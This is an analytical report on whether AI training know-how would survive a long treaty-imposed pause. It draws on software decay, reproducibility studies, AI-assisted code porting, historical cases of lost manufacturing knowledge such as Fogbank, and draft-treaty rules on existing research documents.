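The simplest failure is a missing function. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2* release notes list what version 13.0 removed, including the field that held a chip's clock speed. A program that reads this field no longer compiles, but the notes name a replacement, so a programmer can fix it in minutes. The notes list no replacement for another removed feature, the ability to launch one cooperative job on several chips at once.

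Old hardware also loses support. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2017. Nvidia dropped support for them in CUDA 13.0, released in 2025, and PyTorch 2.14 is the last version with a ready-made build for them, according to PyTorch's *Notice* (2026). V100 owners can keep the old version or compile newer ones themselves, and PyTorch's maintainers still test one such build to catch breakages. If support for the H100 also lasts about eight years from its launch in 2022, it will end around 2030.

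Several problems can accumulate in training software, as they did in metaseq, the code behind OPT, which Meta published in May 2022. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, records the last change in April 2024, with 154 reported issues still open. Meta has since archived the project, so the code is still readable but the project no longer accepts changes.

Anyone can still download metaseq, but installing it is harder. The original instructions required PyTorch 1.10.1, a specific revision of Nvidia's Apex library, an experimental branch of the FairScale library, and a modified copy of Megatron-LM in an engineer's personal account. If the engineer deleted that copy and nobody had saved another, the instructions would fail. PyTorch 1.10.1 also predates the H100, so its ready-made build has no code for that chip.

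Meta's *setup.py*, a later installation script for metaseq, reduces some of this risk because the team had copied the parts it needed from Apex and Megatron-LM into the project. But the script accepts any version of PyTorch from 1.0 onwards, including versions released long after anyone last tested the code. It is also supposed to add the exact code revision to metaseq's version number, but this fails because the script calls a Python module before loading it, and an instruction to ignore errors conceals the failure. A successor trying to match a log to the code that produced it would find the revision missing.

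Engineers on active projects repair such problems all the time. In *Fix apex install bugs*, loadams pinned Apex to one revision for Microsoft's DeepSpeed framework because a packaging file had broken the installation. The useful parts of abandoned projects can also survive elsewhere. PyTorch adopted FairScale's main method of splitting data and parameters, so FairScale keeps its own version mostly for "historical references", and TorchTitan uses a rewritten version. A team that wanted to train a model like OPT today would have little reason to revive metaseq. But a method's survival in newer software depends on people still needing it, and during a pause they might not need one that is useful only for very large runs.

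Numerical differences are harder to notice than a failed installation. Chips round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Frameworks reduce the problem by adding up corrections in a more precise format, but a new library or a different number of chips can still change the order and slightly alter the results.

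Some differences are bugs. The update to CUDA 13.2 fixed a compiler fault, present since version 12.8, that could leave wrong values in a chip's registers without stopping the program. Version 13.2 itself had fixed a fault in matrix multiplication that small tests would never trigger, because it appeared only when the spacing between a matrix's columns in memory exceeded about two gigabytes. A team that froze its software just before these fixes would keep the faults, but updating might produce results that no longer matched the old logs.

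### Measured decay

Nobody appears to have measured how often old cluster software still works, but several studies have tried to run large collections of smaller programs. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2022) tested scripts in the statistics language R from the Harvard Dataverse archive. *OpenSAFELY*, a paper on software for analysing health records, gives the scripts' failure rate after automatic repairs.

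One study drew on 1.4 million Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) from GitHub, according to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025). The success rates come from *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility*. Two newer studies used much smaller samples. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) tested code that accompanied conference papers, and *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) tried to run frozen versions of machine-learning projects.

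| Code | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R scripts, 2010–2020 | More than 9,000 | 74 percent failed, or 56 percent after automatic repairs |
| Jupyter notebooks | Drawn from 1.4 million | 24 percent ran, and 4 percent gave the original results |
| Software-engineering papers, 2023 | 20 | 10 ran fully, 4 partly, and 6 failed |
| Machine-learning projects | 39 | 13 gave usable tests, rising to 24 after limited repairs |

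These rates overstate the effect of age, because much of the code would have failed on anyone else's computer from the start. For example, the automatic repairs to the R scripts corrected file locations that existed only on the author's machine and loaded libraries that the author had forgotten to mention. The studies did not test the code when it was published, so they can't separate the effects of ageing from those of poor packaging.

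In 2015, researchers working on search engines built a set of programs that let anyone with the data reproduce their results by running a single script. Lin and Zhang (2020) found that four years later, most of those programs no longer worked on a modern system. The programs had been packaged well, so changes in the surrounding software are a more likely cause than poor packaging.

Researchers can do much better at rerunning old code if they wrote it themselves. ReScience's *ten years reproducibility challenge* invited researchers to run the code behind an article they had published before 2010, without writing a new version. By August 2020, 35 researchers had entered 43 articles and written 28 reports. Of the 13 reports that had passed peer review, 11 described a success. The entrants were volunteers, who probably chose code they expected to work, and some attempts may have gone unreported.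 After a long pause, a new team would also lack the experienced people who wrote the code.

People who get old code working can record how they did it. *ReproBridge* (2026) tested this on machine-learning experiments by saving the installation steps, a program that starts each experiment, and the reason for every correction. AI agents that later used these records succeeded more often and spent less on the work. Laboratories could do the same for their training software before a pause.

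### From small programs to clusters

Training frameworks can fail for the same reasons as notebooks, since both are largely Python programs that load dozens of packages. But the rates in these studies say little about how long a determined team would need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a framework relies on 200 components and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking in any year. The chance that everything still works after ten years is

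0.999^(200 × 10) ≈ 13.5 percent

But on average, only two components would have broken. A competent engineer might repair the framework in a week, even if a study that tried it only once would probably record a failure.

Professional teams also test their frameworks much more thoroughly than scientists test a script for one article. But the comparison is too optimistic in another way, because cluster software depends more on its hardware. *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (2025) warns that such work may rely on features of machines that later disappear, and that most software decays without maintenance. Repairs to a framework are also harder to check than repairs to a notebook, which can be tested on a laptop in minutes, because a framework that passes every test on eight chips may still hang on 8,000.

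### A frozen environment

A pause could slow software rot by slowing the changes that cause it. If a treaty restricted chip research, as some proposals would, Nvidia would have fewer new chip generations to support and less reason to drop old ones. Companies would also keep running their existing models, which requires working drivers, fast matrix multiplication and, for the largest models, communication between chips. Engineers would therefore maintain much of this software for commercial reasons.

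People maintaining training software during a pause would not freeze it completely, because they would still have to fix security holes and replace broken machines with whatever was available. Time alone also breaks some software. Programs that store the date as a signed 32-bit count of seconds will run out of numbers in January 2038, in the middle of the pause that *AI 2040* proposes. Modern systems mostly use a larger count, but an old component or file format might not.

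Serving a model also leaves much of the training software idle, including the optimiser, the averaging of corrections and the checkpointing of a run in progress. Permitted training runs would use those parts. At the MIRI draft's rate, the largest of them would take 1,600 chip-weeks, or 400 H100s for four weeks. If those chips failed as often as the ones that trained Llama 3, the recovery software would have to handle about five failures during the run. In a four-month run on 10,000 chips, it would have to handle nearly 600, some of them while it was still recovering from another.

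The same legal computation could instead run on 10,000 chips for little more than a day. If the treaty's inspectors approved short runs like this, engineers could keep testing communication across a large cluster without training a prohibited model. These runs would miss faults that take weeks to develop, such as the growing index that slowed SmolLM3's training, and they would also keep a potential violator's skills fresh.

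Software rot could hinder a lawful restart more than a secret breakout. A lawful team might have to adapt old code to the chips and software of a later decade. A violator who had hidden a complete cluster, with its original software and spare parts, could avoid most of that work. The hidden machines would age, but the software would remain compatible with them for as long as they worked.

### Containers and archives

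Engineers can preserve a program and its libraries in a container image, a file that lets another computer run the same software. The best-known tool, Docker, builds the image from a Dockerfile, a short recipe that may fetch packages from the internet. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) tested the recipes in 2,000 GitHub projects and found that only 56 percent still produced an image. Without special configuration, only 2.7 percent of those images were bit-for-bit identical when rebuilt. An archive should therefore keep the finished image as well as the recipe.

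Saved images have weaknesses too. They are large, usually tied to one type of hardware, and impractical to modify (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026, *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*). A container also shares the core of the host computer's operating system, so the driver, the firmware and the network remain outside it. Nvidia designs newer drivers to run programs built for older versions of CUDA, so a team can replace an old driver without rebuilding the software that depends on it, as long as the new driver still supports the chip.

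Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, keeps copies of projects in case they disappear from their original websites. According to Courtès (2020), in *Nature on the Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge*, some entrants in the challenge recovered old programs from the archive, while others used floppy disks. Such an archive can preserve a training framework's code and change history, but a successor also needs the compiled packages, the original cluster's configuration and a cluster to run on.

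Museums and hobbyists often run old programs on emulators, which imitate obsolete computers in software. This works because modern computers are much faster than the machines they imitate. A team with no H100s could use an emulator to check what a small piece of code does, but emulating thousands of H100s on ordinary processors would be far too slow to train a frontier model.

### Porting old code with AI agents

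If the old environment no longer exists, a team can port the code, which means adapting it to a new one. AI agents have made porting much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents moved the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

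Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents worked on the remaining files at the same time. For each piece of new code, two other agents looked for mistakes without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. The agents then worked through the compiler's errors and the failing tests. The whole job cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

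The project depended on its tests. Bun already had a suite that made more than a million checks, written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. The new version passed them all on every platform before Sumner merged it, but it still introduced 19 known bugs, which the team later fixed. In one, a necessary operation was inside a check that Rust removes from the finished program, so the code failed for users even though it worked in the developers' version.

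Another fault appeared only at scale. A temporary value that an agent left in the code cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests never reached the lower limit, but some real projects did. A port of a training framework could easily contain a similar mistake, such as a buffer large enough for 500 chips but too small for 10,000.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often weak tests accept wrong repairs in *Accepted but Wrong*. They used 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite, and assembled possible repairs from prewritten fragments of code. Tests on typical inputs accepted 41 percent of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen from the release note that described the change, reduced this to 6.5 percent. When the commercial model GPT-5.6-luna wrote whole programs, adding the unusual input reduced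 the share of wrong programs accepted only from 71 to 48 percent, though the model wrote few wrong programs.

Release notes should therefore be archived with the code, so that a later team can see what to test. But some faults in a training framework appear only when it runs on a large cluster. Renting 10,000 chips for a day at $2 an hour each would cost $480,000, nearly three times as much as the entire Bun port. A violator would also have to use some of its breakout time for such tests.

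A later team could use old training records to check ported software with less compute. It could load one of the K2 Team's intermediate checkpoints, repeat the next 1,000 steps and compare the loss with the original log. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this would take about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which the MIRI draft would allow without approval. The losses would not match exactly, so the team would need to know how much they normally vary, as *ReproBridge* does when it compares results. The check would catch many mistakes in the arithmetic, but it would not show whether the software could keep 10,000 chips working together for four months.

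## Manufacturing know-how lost although records survived

A product made on a line reopened from old documents, like a ported program, can pass all its tests and still lack something that nobody knew to test for. The best-known case is Fogbank, a material in American nuclear warheads. Its makers stopped production around 1989 and left records, but their successors, who started in 2000, needed about eight years to make it again.

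### A material that came out too pure

Fogbank is a material in the W76, a warhead that submarines carry on Trident missiles. The US government keeps Fogbank's composition and exact purpose secret. The government closed the production line at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee in the early 1990s and later dismantled most of the line, since nobody expected to need more Fogbank.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life by decades, for which it needed new Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that NNSA had kept few records of the process, that almost everyone with production experience had retired or left, and that only a small pilot plant was still standing. NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new plant two years before full production, practise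 in the pilot plant until then, and consider a substitute material.

NNSA fell short on every part of this plan. The new plant opened about a year late. NNSA used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to other warheads and did less work at the plant than intended. It shelved the substitute, partly because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before. NNSA had warned in its review of an earlier refurbishment that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

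Los Alamos, the laboratory responsible for the W76's nuclear design, gave a technical account in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which quotes the journal, reports that staff worked out the process from historical records. They tried to make the new plant equivalent to the old one while meeting modern safety rules. But some of the old design records were vague, and some of the new equipment was similar but not identical to the original. The resulting Fogbank did not meet the requirements.

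In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems in the final batches and launched an emergency effort called Code Blue. The engineers changed several steps of the process at once. They missed the deadline, but by spring 2008 the plant was making usable material. They still didn't know what had been wrong or which change had fixed it.

They found the cause only afterwards. Modern cleaning methods removed a substance that the old methods had left in one of the ingredients. That substance left behind an impurity that Fogbank needed to form the right structure. The original makers had relied on the impurity without knowing it, and their specification set a maximum for it but no minimum. A newcomer could therefore follow every written rule and still make a bad product. The plant now adds the substance and monitors the amount.

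The original makers had also noted failures like the ones in the new plant, although they had not traced them to the impurity. A record of bad batches can preserve evidence of a cause that its writers never identified, which they would have left out of a tidy procedure. Similarly, a raw training log can preserve evidence that a polished playbook would leave out.

### The price of relearning

NNSA completed the first refurbished W76 in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, with $22 million spent on fixing Fogbank production, $23 million on reviving the substitute as a fallback, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby. Retellings often misreport these costs. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, for example, presents the whole $69 million as money spent in the final year of the search for a workable process. Fixing production cost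 less than a third of that, about 0.7 percent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the W76 programme to cost.

The dates suggest that NNSA estimated fairly well how hard the process would be to relearn. It allowed two years, from March 2005 to early 2007, to perfect the process in the new plant. The plant opened around spring 2006 and produced good material by spring 2008, about two years later. GAO notes that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's. If the plant had been finished on time, outsiders might not have noticed any delay from the impurity.

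Poor management may therefore be as much to blame as lost skill, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) argues. The builders started with an unrealistic schedule, then argued with NNSA over which safety rules applied, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority to settle the dispute. A lawful restart of AI training could face all of these problems. A violator with a hidden cluster already running would avoid many of them, so its breakout time would depend more on how long it took to relearn the lost skills.

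### Whether NNSA lost the recipe

NNSA denies that it lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. It said so in August 2009, when it published answers to common questions, including whether GAO's sentence about few records and departed staff was true. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the answers in full. NNSA blamed its difficulties on the decision to dismantle the plant and the usual trouble of starting a complex process from scratch, although it admitted that retirements had made the job harder.

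GAO's and NNSA's accounts conflict less than they seem to. GAO was probably right that there were few records, and NNSA was right that a recipe of some kind survived. The Los Alamos staff had enough records to reconstruct a process, but the reconstruction was incomplete because some of the records were vague. NNSA had a reason to play down the loss, since the audit had embarrassed it, but GAO was auditing NNSA's management and did not try to explain the chemistry.

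On either account, the original makers didn't know that the process needed the impurity, so they could not have recorded this need even if they had written down everything they knew. Records of each batch's impurity level and quality might still have helped, because someone could have compared the two and quickly seen the connection.

Fogbank is therefore an imperfect example of tacit knowledge. The novices MacKenzie and Spinardi described could learn judgement from senior designers, but even the best technician at Y-12 in the 1980s could not have taught a novice about the impurity. Returning veterans could have helped with the vague records and the choice of equipment, but the bad batches would have puzzled them too.

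### Other things that records lack

Discussions of lost skill usually pair Fogbank with the F-1 rocket engine. Five F-1s lifted each Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The drawings and several complete engines survive, despite a popular myth that NASA lost the plans. In the late 1960s, the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, also ran a project to document how it made the engine in case anyone wanted to restart production.

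The drawings do not record everything workers did to build a finished engine. Welders and machinists built each F-1 largely by hand and adjusted parts until they fitted and worked, so every engine differed slightly from the plans and from the others. In 2012 and 2013, young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center took a stored engine apart to see what its builders had done. They scanned the parts and test-fired the gas generator, which drives the engine's pumps. They did not try to build a new F-1, so nobody knows how long that would take.

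Rebuilding the F-1 would also require finding suppliers. Paul Shawcross, then at NASA's Office of Inspector General, said the hard part of remaking a Saturn V would be finding companies that could still supply parts to 1960s specifications. An archive can list a valve's supplier, but that doesn't help much if the supplier has closed.

Weapons laboratories have the same problem with drawings. In a press article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, the director of one laboratory's simulation programme recalls that his colleagues did many things under deadline pressure without recording them and worked from drawings nobody had updated.

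A team with both veterans and documents can still have a lot to relearn. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how the Soviet biological weapons programme moved a production process to a new site in the 1980s. The new site received detailed written procedures, but it still needed specialists from the old site and years of adjustment. The procedures described a process that worked with the old site's equipment and staff, and nobody could write down in advance what would have to change at the new one.

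A record can also preserve a requirement without the reason for it, so that people keep following the requirement after it is obsolete. While NNSA was preparing to make Fogbank, it was refurbishing a bomb called the B61 to meet military requirements from the 1960s. One of the bomb's plastics failed under certain conditions, so NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a better one but could not make it hold the right shape. The armed forces no longer used those conditions, but GAO found that the military took two years to tell NNSA so and another two to change the requirement. NNSA then took the original plastic, which it could no longer make, from bombs it was dismantling.

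Written records also preserve simple mistakes. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository. According to another press article that the Los Alamos Study Group reposted, emails between contractors suggested that a typing error in a revised manual may have contributed to the accident. Someone restarting the work years later would have no reason to trust an older edition of the manual over the newest one.

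A company can also own the right documents and be unable to use them. An anonymous engineer describes such a case in Isegoria's *Institutional memory and reverse smuggling* (2011). His old employer hired him back to explain how its chemical plant worked, because he remembered how the pieces fitted together and had private copies of the paperwork. In a longer version, *institutional memory*, he explains that rules protecting trade secrets had made the official copies so slow to obtain that engineers kept their own. Officially, the company had a complete digital archive and he had no documents, so he had to smuggle his copies back in. The story is impossible to check, but AI companies that restrict access to their research notes could easily create the same situation.

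| Case | What survived | What was missing | Could the original staff have written it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Some process records, a pilot plant | The reason the process worked | No, but they could have kept fuller measurements |
| F-1 engine | Drawings, complete engines | Workers' adjustments, suppliers | The adjustments, in part |
| Soviet transfer | Detailed procedures, some veterans | How to adapt the process to another site | Only in part |
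| B61 bomb | A military requirement | The fact that it no longer applied | Yes |
| Chemical plant | A digital archive | Quick access, and a sense of what mattered | Yes |

### Restarts that worked

Engineers have also rebuilt complicated machines from very poor records. Britain's Colossus computers helped decrypt German messages in the Second World War. Afterwards, the government had most of them broken up and the drawings burned. In 1993 Tony Sale, an engineer and museum curator, began rebuilding one from eight wartime photographs and fragments of circuit diagrams that former staff had kept against the rules. His team had a basic version working by 1996 and spent roughly another decade completing it.

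The Manchester Baby is a similar case. In 1948 it became the first electronic computer to run a program stored in its own memory. Christopher Burton led a group that built a working replica for the 50th anniversary, using photographs, notebooks and the few surviving technical papers.

Both teams could ask people who had worked on the originals, so these cases do not show that records are enough by themselves. The tasks also suited reconstruction. A trained engineer can work out the logic of an electronic circuit from a partial diagram, and the builders could test each section as they finished it. Colossus contained many standard telephone parts, which its team could salvage from old exchanges. The replicas only had to do what the originals had done, whereas the new Fogbank had to match the old material closely, because the United States no longer tested nuclear weapons and the Navy preferred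 a material with a record of successful tests.

From 1952 to 1989, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores, called pits, in the American nuclear stockpile. Its staff documented everything as they worked, and hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and drawings ended up in a vault in Denver, according to *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020). Los Alamos National Laboratory took over the work and was producing pits for the stockpile by 2007, as its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2007) announced.

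That restart succeeded, but the well-documented pits took about 11 years from 1996, when the government gave Los Alamos the job. The poorly documented Fogbank took eight. The comparison is imperfect because pits are harder to make and the laboratory had to certify them without a nuclear test, though it had also been handling plutonium all along. Still, it suggests that a fuller archive does not guarantee a fast restart.

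### Why the losses are famous

Stories of lost skill spread more easily than stories of production lines that reopened without incident. Fogbank has a secret material, a silly name and a neat twist, and few people would retell the episode if the first batches had been good. Suppose, with invented figures, that one restart in ten runs into serious trouble, that half of the troubled restarts become known, and that only one smooth restart in a hundred does. The share of known cases that involve trouble is then

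(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85 percent

although the true share is 10 percent.

Before the W76, NNSA and its predecessor refurbished another warhead, the W87. GAO reports that design and production problems added more than $300 million and about two years, over four times the cost of the Fogbank trouble and twice the delay. The causes included weak management, a production system that had fallen out of use, and the training of technicians. Few people outside the field have heard of this case because Fogbank makes a better story, but the W87 is probably a better guide to what usually goes wrong in a restart, since ordinary lack of practice is much more common than a secret ingredient.

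Delays seem to be normal in this kind of work. GAO had recommended that NNSA draw up a realistic schedule for the W76. It later noted that NNSA had never acted on this, and that the same problem persisted in four newer weapons programmes. People who retell the Fogbank story also have their own purposes. Some politicians and officials used it to argue for new warheads and factories. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* draws the opposite lesson, that the existing programmes were good enough once Fogbank got some attention.

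The bias also runs in the other direction. If a company looks at its old files, decides that it can't restart a product and buys something else, the loss is never reported. Nobody has a list of all the restarts that organisations have attempted or considered, so we can learn from these cases how records fail, but not how often.

The repair of old software before the year 2000 was a large success, in contrast to Fogbank. Companies had to correct billions of lines of code that stored years as two digits. Desmond (2016), in *Chasing Fogbank*, recalls retired programmers returning to work on code that most people had forgotten. The work was expensive, but few serious failures followed. As with Colossus, veterans were still available, but they might not be after a long pause.

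### The impurity in a training run

Copied files should help a successor a great deal because, unlike a remade batch of Fogbank, they include everything in the original, whether or not anyone knows it matters. If the pretraining data contains some overlooked material that makes a model better at reasoning, an exact copy contains it too. Y-12's engineers had to buy and clean new ingredients, and they lost the impurity in the process.

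The protection lasts only until somebody replaces or improves something. A team restarting after a pause might replace an old dataset with a new crawl of the web, use a stricter filter, or have a better AI model write the synthetic text. These are all sensible improvements, as better cleaning was at Y-12. Trouble is also more likely in the data than in the program. Old training software has often lost a component it needs, but it will then usually stop or report an error, whereas training on the wrong data only makes the model somewhat worse.

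In 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained language models on web text with and without its most toxic pages. The models trained on filtered text produced less toxic language, but they were also worse at recognising it. A developer who wanted a model to moderate an online forum would have needed to keep some of the toxic pages.

A second example comes from reinforcement learning. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a math model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family gained about 21 points on a standard test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29 when trained with correct ones. Random rewards did little for models from Meta or Ai2. The researchers suspected that training brought out a habit of reasoning in code that the Qwen model had learned in pretraining. Methods that work on Qwen may therefore depend on something in Alibaba's unpublished data. Most open projects that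 tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning started from Qwen2.5 models, so a team that followed their recipes exactly with another base model could get disappointing results and find no mistake in its work.

AI developers can at least look for such a cause with fewer resources than Y-12 needed. If a team suspected 50 differences between its data and the original, it could test each one by training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. All 50 tests would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about four days on 16 H100s at the rate assumed in the MIRI draft. If the cause was two differences acting together, the team would have to test 1,225 pairs, which would take about 15 weeks on the same chips. A violator could run these tests on a tiny part of its cluster.

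Small tests reveal only the causes that matter at small scale, though. NNSA's pilot plant was equivalent to a small training run. The engineers learned from it that certain techniques strongly affected quality, but they still had bad batches in the full plant. They had also done less pilot work than planned, and the rest might have revealed more.

A training team also has more freedom over the result, since it can build any model that does the job rather than match an old one, and it can measure directly whether the model does the job. It can also reuse the old product, as NNSA did with the B61's plastic. A team that starts from a surviving open-weight model doesn't need to know why that model's pretraining worked, unless it needs a stronger base model than any that survives.

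A hurried team would probably proceed as the Code Blue engineers did, who changed many things at once, got a good product and worked out the reason later. That would satisfy a violator in a race, but a laboratory restarting lawfully would have more reason to worry, because it might not know which changes the model's safety depended on.

### How Los Alamos keeps its knowledge now

Los Alamos National Laboratory now treats preserving knowledge as a job in its own right. In June 2019 it opened the National Security Research Center to make its old records easier to find, according to the laboratory's *The Vault* (2020). The collection goes back to the Manhattan Project and includes millions of documents. In spring 2026 the laboratory devoted an issue of its magazine to preserving knowledge.

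Surviving documents can be hard to search. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes Terrier, an AI search tool for the classified network. Its developers began by interviewing weapons experts and mapping how the field's main concepts relate to one another, so that a computer could connect documents that use different terms. They then needed to index the collection. They estimated that cataloguing eight decades of paper by hand would take about 2,000 person-years, or 20 years for a staff of 100, not counting new documents.

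Software was faster but at first inaccurate. Older programs misread many typed and handwritten pages, so Terrier filed those pages under the wrong subjects. In the past two years the team has rescanned documents with better tools and used language models to produce summaries and keywords, which weapons experts can review. Researchers can now use Terrier as a chatbot that answers questions with passages from its more than two million documents instead of composing a general reply. The developers also had to make sure that users see only material for which they have both clearance and a need to know.

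Terrier would have made the old Fogbank records easier to find and might have helped the engineers notice the reports of bad batches sooner. It could not have found an explanation that nobody had written down, though it might have suggested one if the files had contained enough measurements to compare.

The laboratory relies on teaching as well as its archive. Jason Kritter, who runs the division in charge of its weapons data, praises the Rocky Flats records for helping with today's pit production, but he also stresses mentoring, which passes on lessons that manuals and databases do not contain. The press article in which the simulation director recalled the outdated drawings also describes a formal three-year course in weapons design. One of its star lecturers was the physicist Richter, who had led the design group from 1978 to 1981. The laboratory had brought him back at 67 to teach and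 to write one of the basic textbooks.

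## Sealing, escrowing or destroying training documents

Los Alamos pays people to keep old documents usable because the United States intends to keep its weapons. Governments that wanted a training pause to last might instead make training documents harder to use, which would reduce the minimum know-how that would survive. The MIRI draft limits what people may do with research but has no rule for the files that companies already hold.

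### What the MIRI draft forbids

Article VIII of the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted covers four kinds of "Restricted Research": improvements in training general-purpose AI that would bring large gains in ability or efficiency, training methods that would work outside monitored data centres, advances in making AI chips, and the design of better chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. An international technical body would class each restricted activity as either Banned or Controlled, and people could continue Controlled activities under monitoring.

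Countries also may not "assist, encourage, or share" Banned Research. That rules out funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, among other things. The list is long so that nobody can escape the ban by dividing the work among countries. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to run experiments on chips in a third, all three countries would be responsible.

It is unclear whether these words apply to documents that already exist. The first category covers "improvements", and a method that every laboratory used before the pause is hard to call an improvement. A trick that only one company knows is a harder case, since publishing it would improve everyone else's training. The category on training outside monitored data centres does not mention improvements, so it could cover a 2024 paper on decentralised training. The draft does not define "hosting", which could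 mean giving researchers somewhere to work or keeping their paper on a website. Neither Article VIII nor Article IX, which deals with compliance, requires anyone to take down, hand over or delete an existing file.

The answer could also change during the pause, because the technical body may change which research is restricted. In an emergency, its director can make a change immediately, and it can stand for up to thirty days before the United States and China have to approve it. Material already taught in a university course could then become Banned Research.

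Under the draft's list of approved techniques, a lawful team could read old documents about any method, but it could use only listed methods in a training run large enough to need permission. Making the list public would unintentionally hint at which techniques regulators considered dangerous, because a well-known technique missing from it would probably have been left out for that reason.

Under Article IX, each country would assign an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, monitor their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These checks cover people and current work, so an auditor might notice a banned experiment but would have no inventory of old files to compare with those an organisation still holds. The closest thing to an archive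 in the draft is a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, which governments could extend to older secrets.

An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is broader. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

| | The book's draft treaty | The MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
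| Improvements in training | Any gain in ability or efficiency | Large gains |
| AI research outside machine learning | All of it | Only what would bring superintelligence materially closer |
| Checks on former researchers | Interviews, employment and whereabouts | Interviews and employment |
| List of approved techniques | No | Yes |
| Who approves lasting changes to the boundaries | A council of 15 countries | The United States and China, at first |
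| Rule for existing documents | None | None |

The book's version of the treaty would let regulators ban a paper describing a way to cut a training run's computation by 2 percent. That would keep more new knowledge out of the written record, but this version is no clearer than the later agreement about existing knowledge.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up paper by the agreement's lead author, lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing limits on research, including official review before publication. Another is to secure the algorithms and data that AI organisations already have. Scher expects this to delay secret projects at first but not to give lasting assurance, partly because algorithmic secrets are hard to guard. Outsiders would also still have the open literature.

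### Documents that are already public

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft's outright prohibitions are much narrower and include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports.

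The United States made a similar choice about model weights in January 2025. Its rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones, because officials judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the threat (summarised in Caixin Global, 2025). That May, the Trump administration announced it would scrap the rule. These are trade controls, and a government frightened enough to sign a pause might go further. Still, both exemptions reflect how little an export licence can do about a file that people around the world have already downloaded.

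The United States has tried to suppress knowledge that people worked out from public sources. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on open literature and interviews, and had no access to secret files.

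The order held for about six months. Then a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur containing much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. As Scher and colleagues note, the Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine violates the right to free speech. The doctrine is still in force, but the attempt to enforce it here made the article's subject famous.

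An exemption for public documents also gives companies a way around a pause, because a developer that opposed the agreement could publish its archive the day before the agreement took effect, and nobody could then recall it. To prevent this, governments would have to protect unpublished records while they were still negotiating. Chinese officials discussed one way to do so in July 2026, which was to make stealing or leaking proprietary AI model technology a national-security offence, according to RANE (2026).

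### Four ways to treat the private record

Governments could let companies keep, share or delete their unpublished files. They could seal the files in place, so that each company would keep its own archive but inspectors would lock it and log every visit. They could require escrow, in which outside holders would keep the archive and could release it only under agreed conditions, and the company would delete its other copies. Or they could order companies to destroy all the files.

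| Option | Delay to a breakout | Safe resumption | Safety research | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave open | None | Good if companies keep the files | Depends on each company | Weak, since a company may delete evidence |
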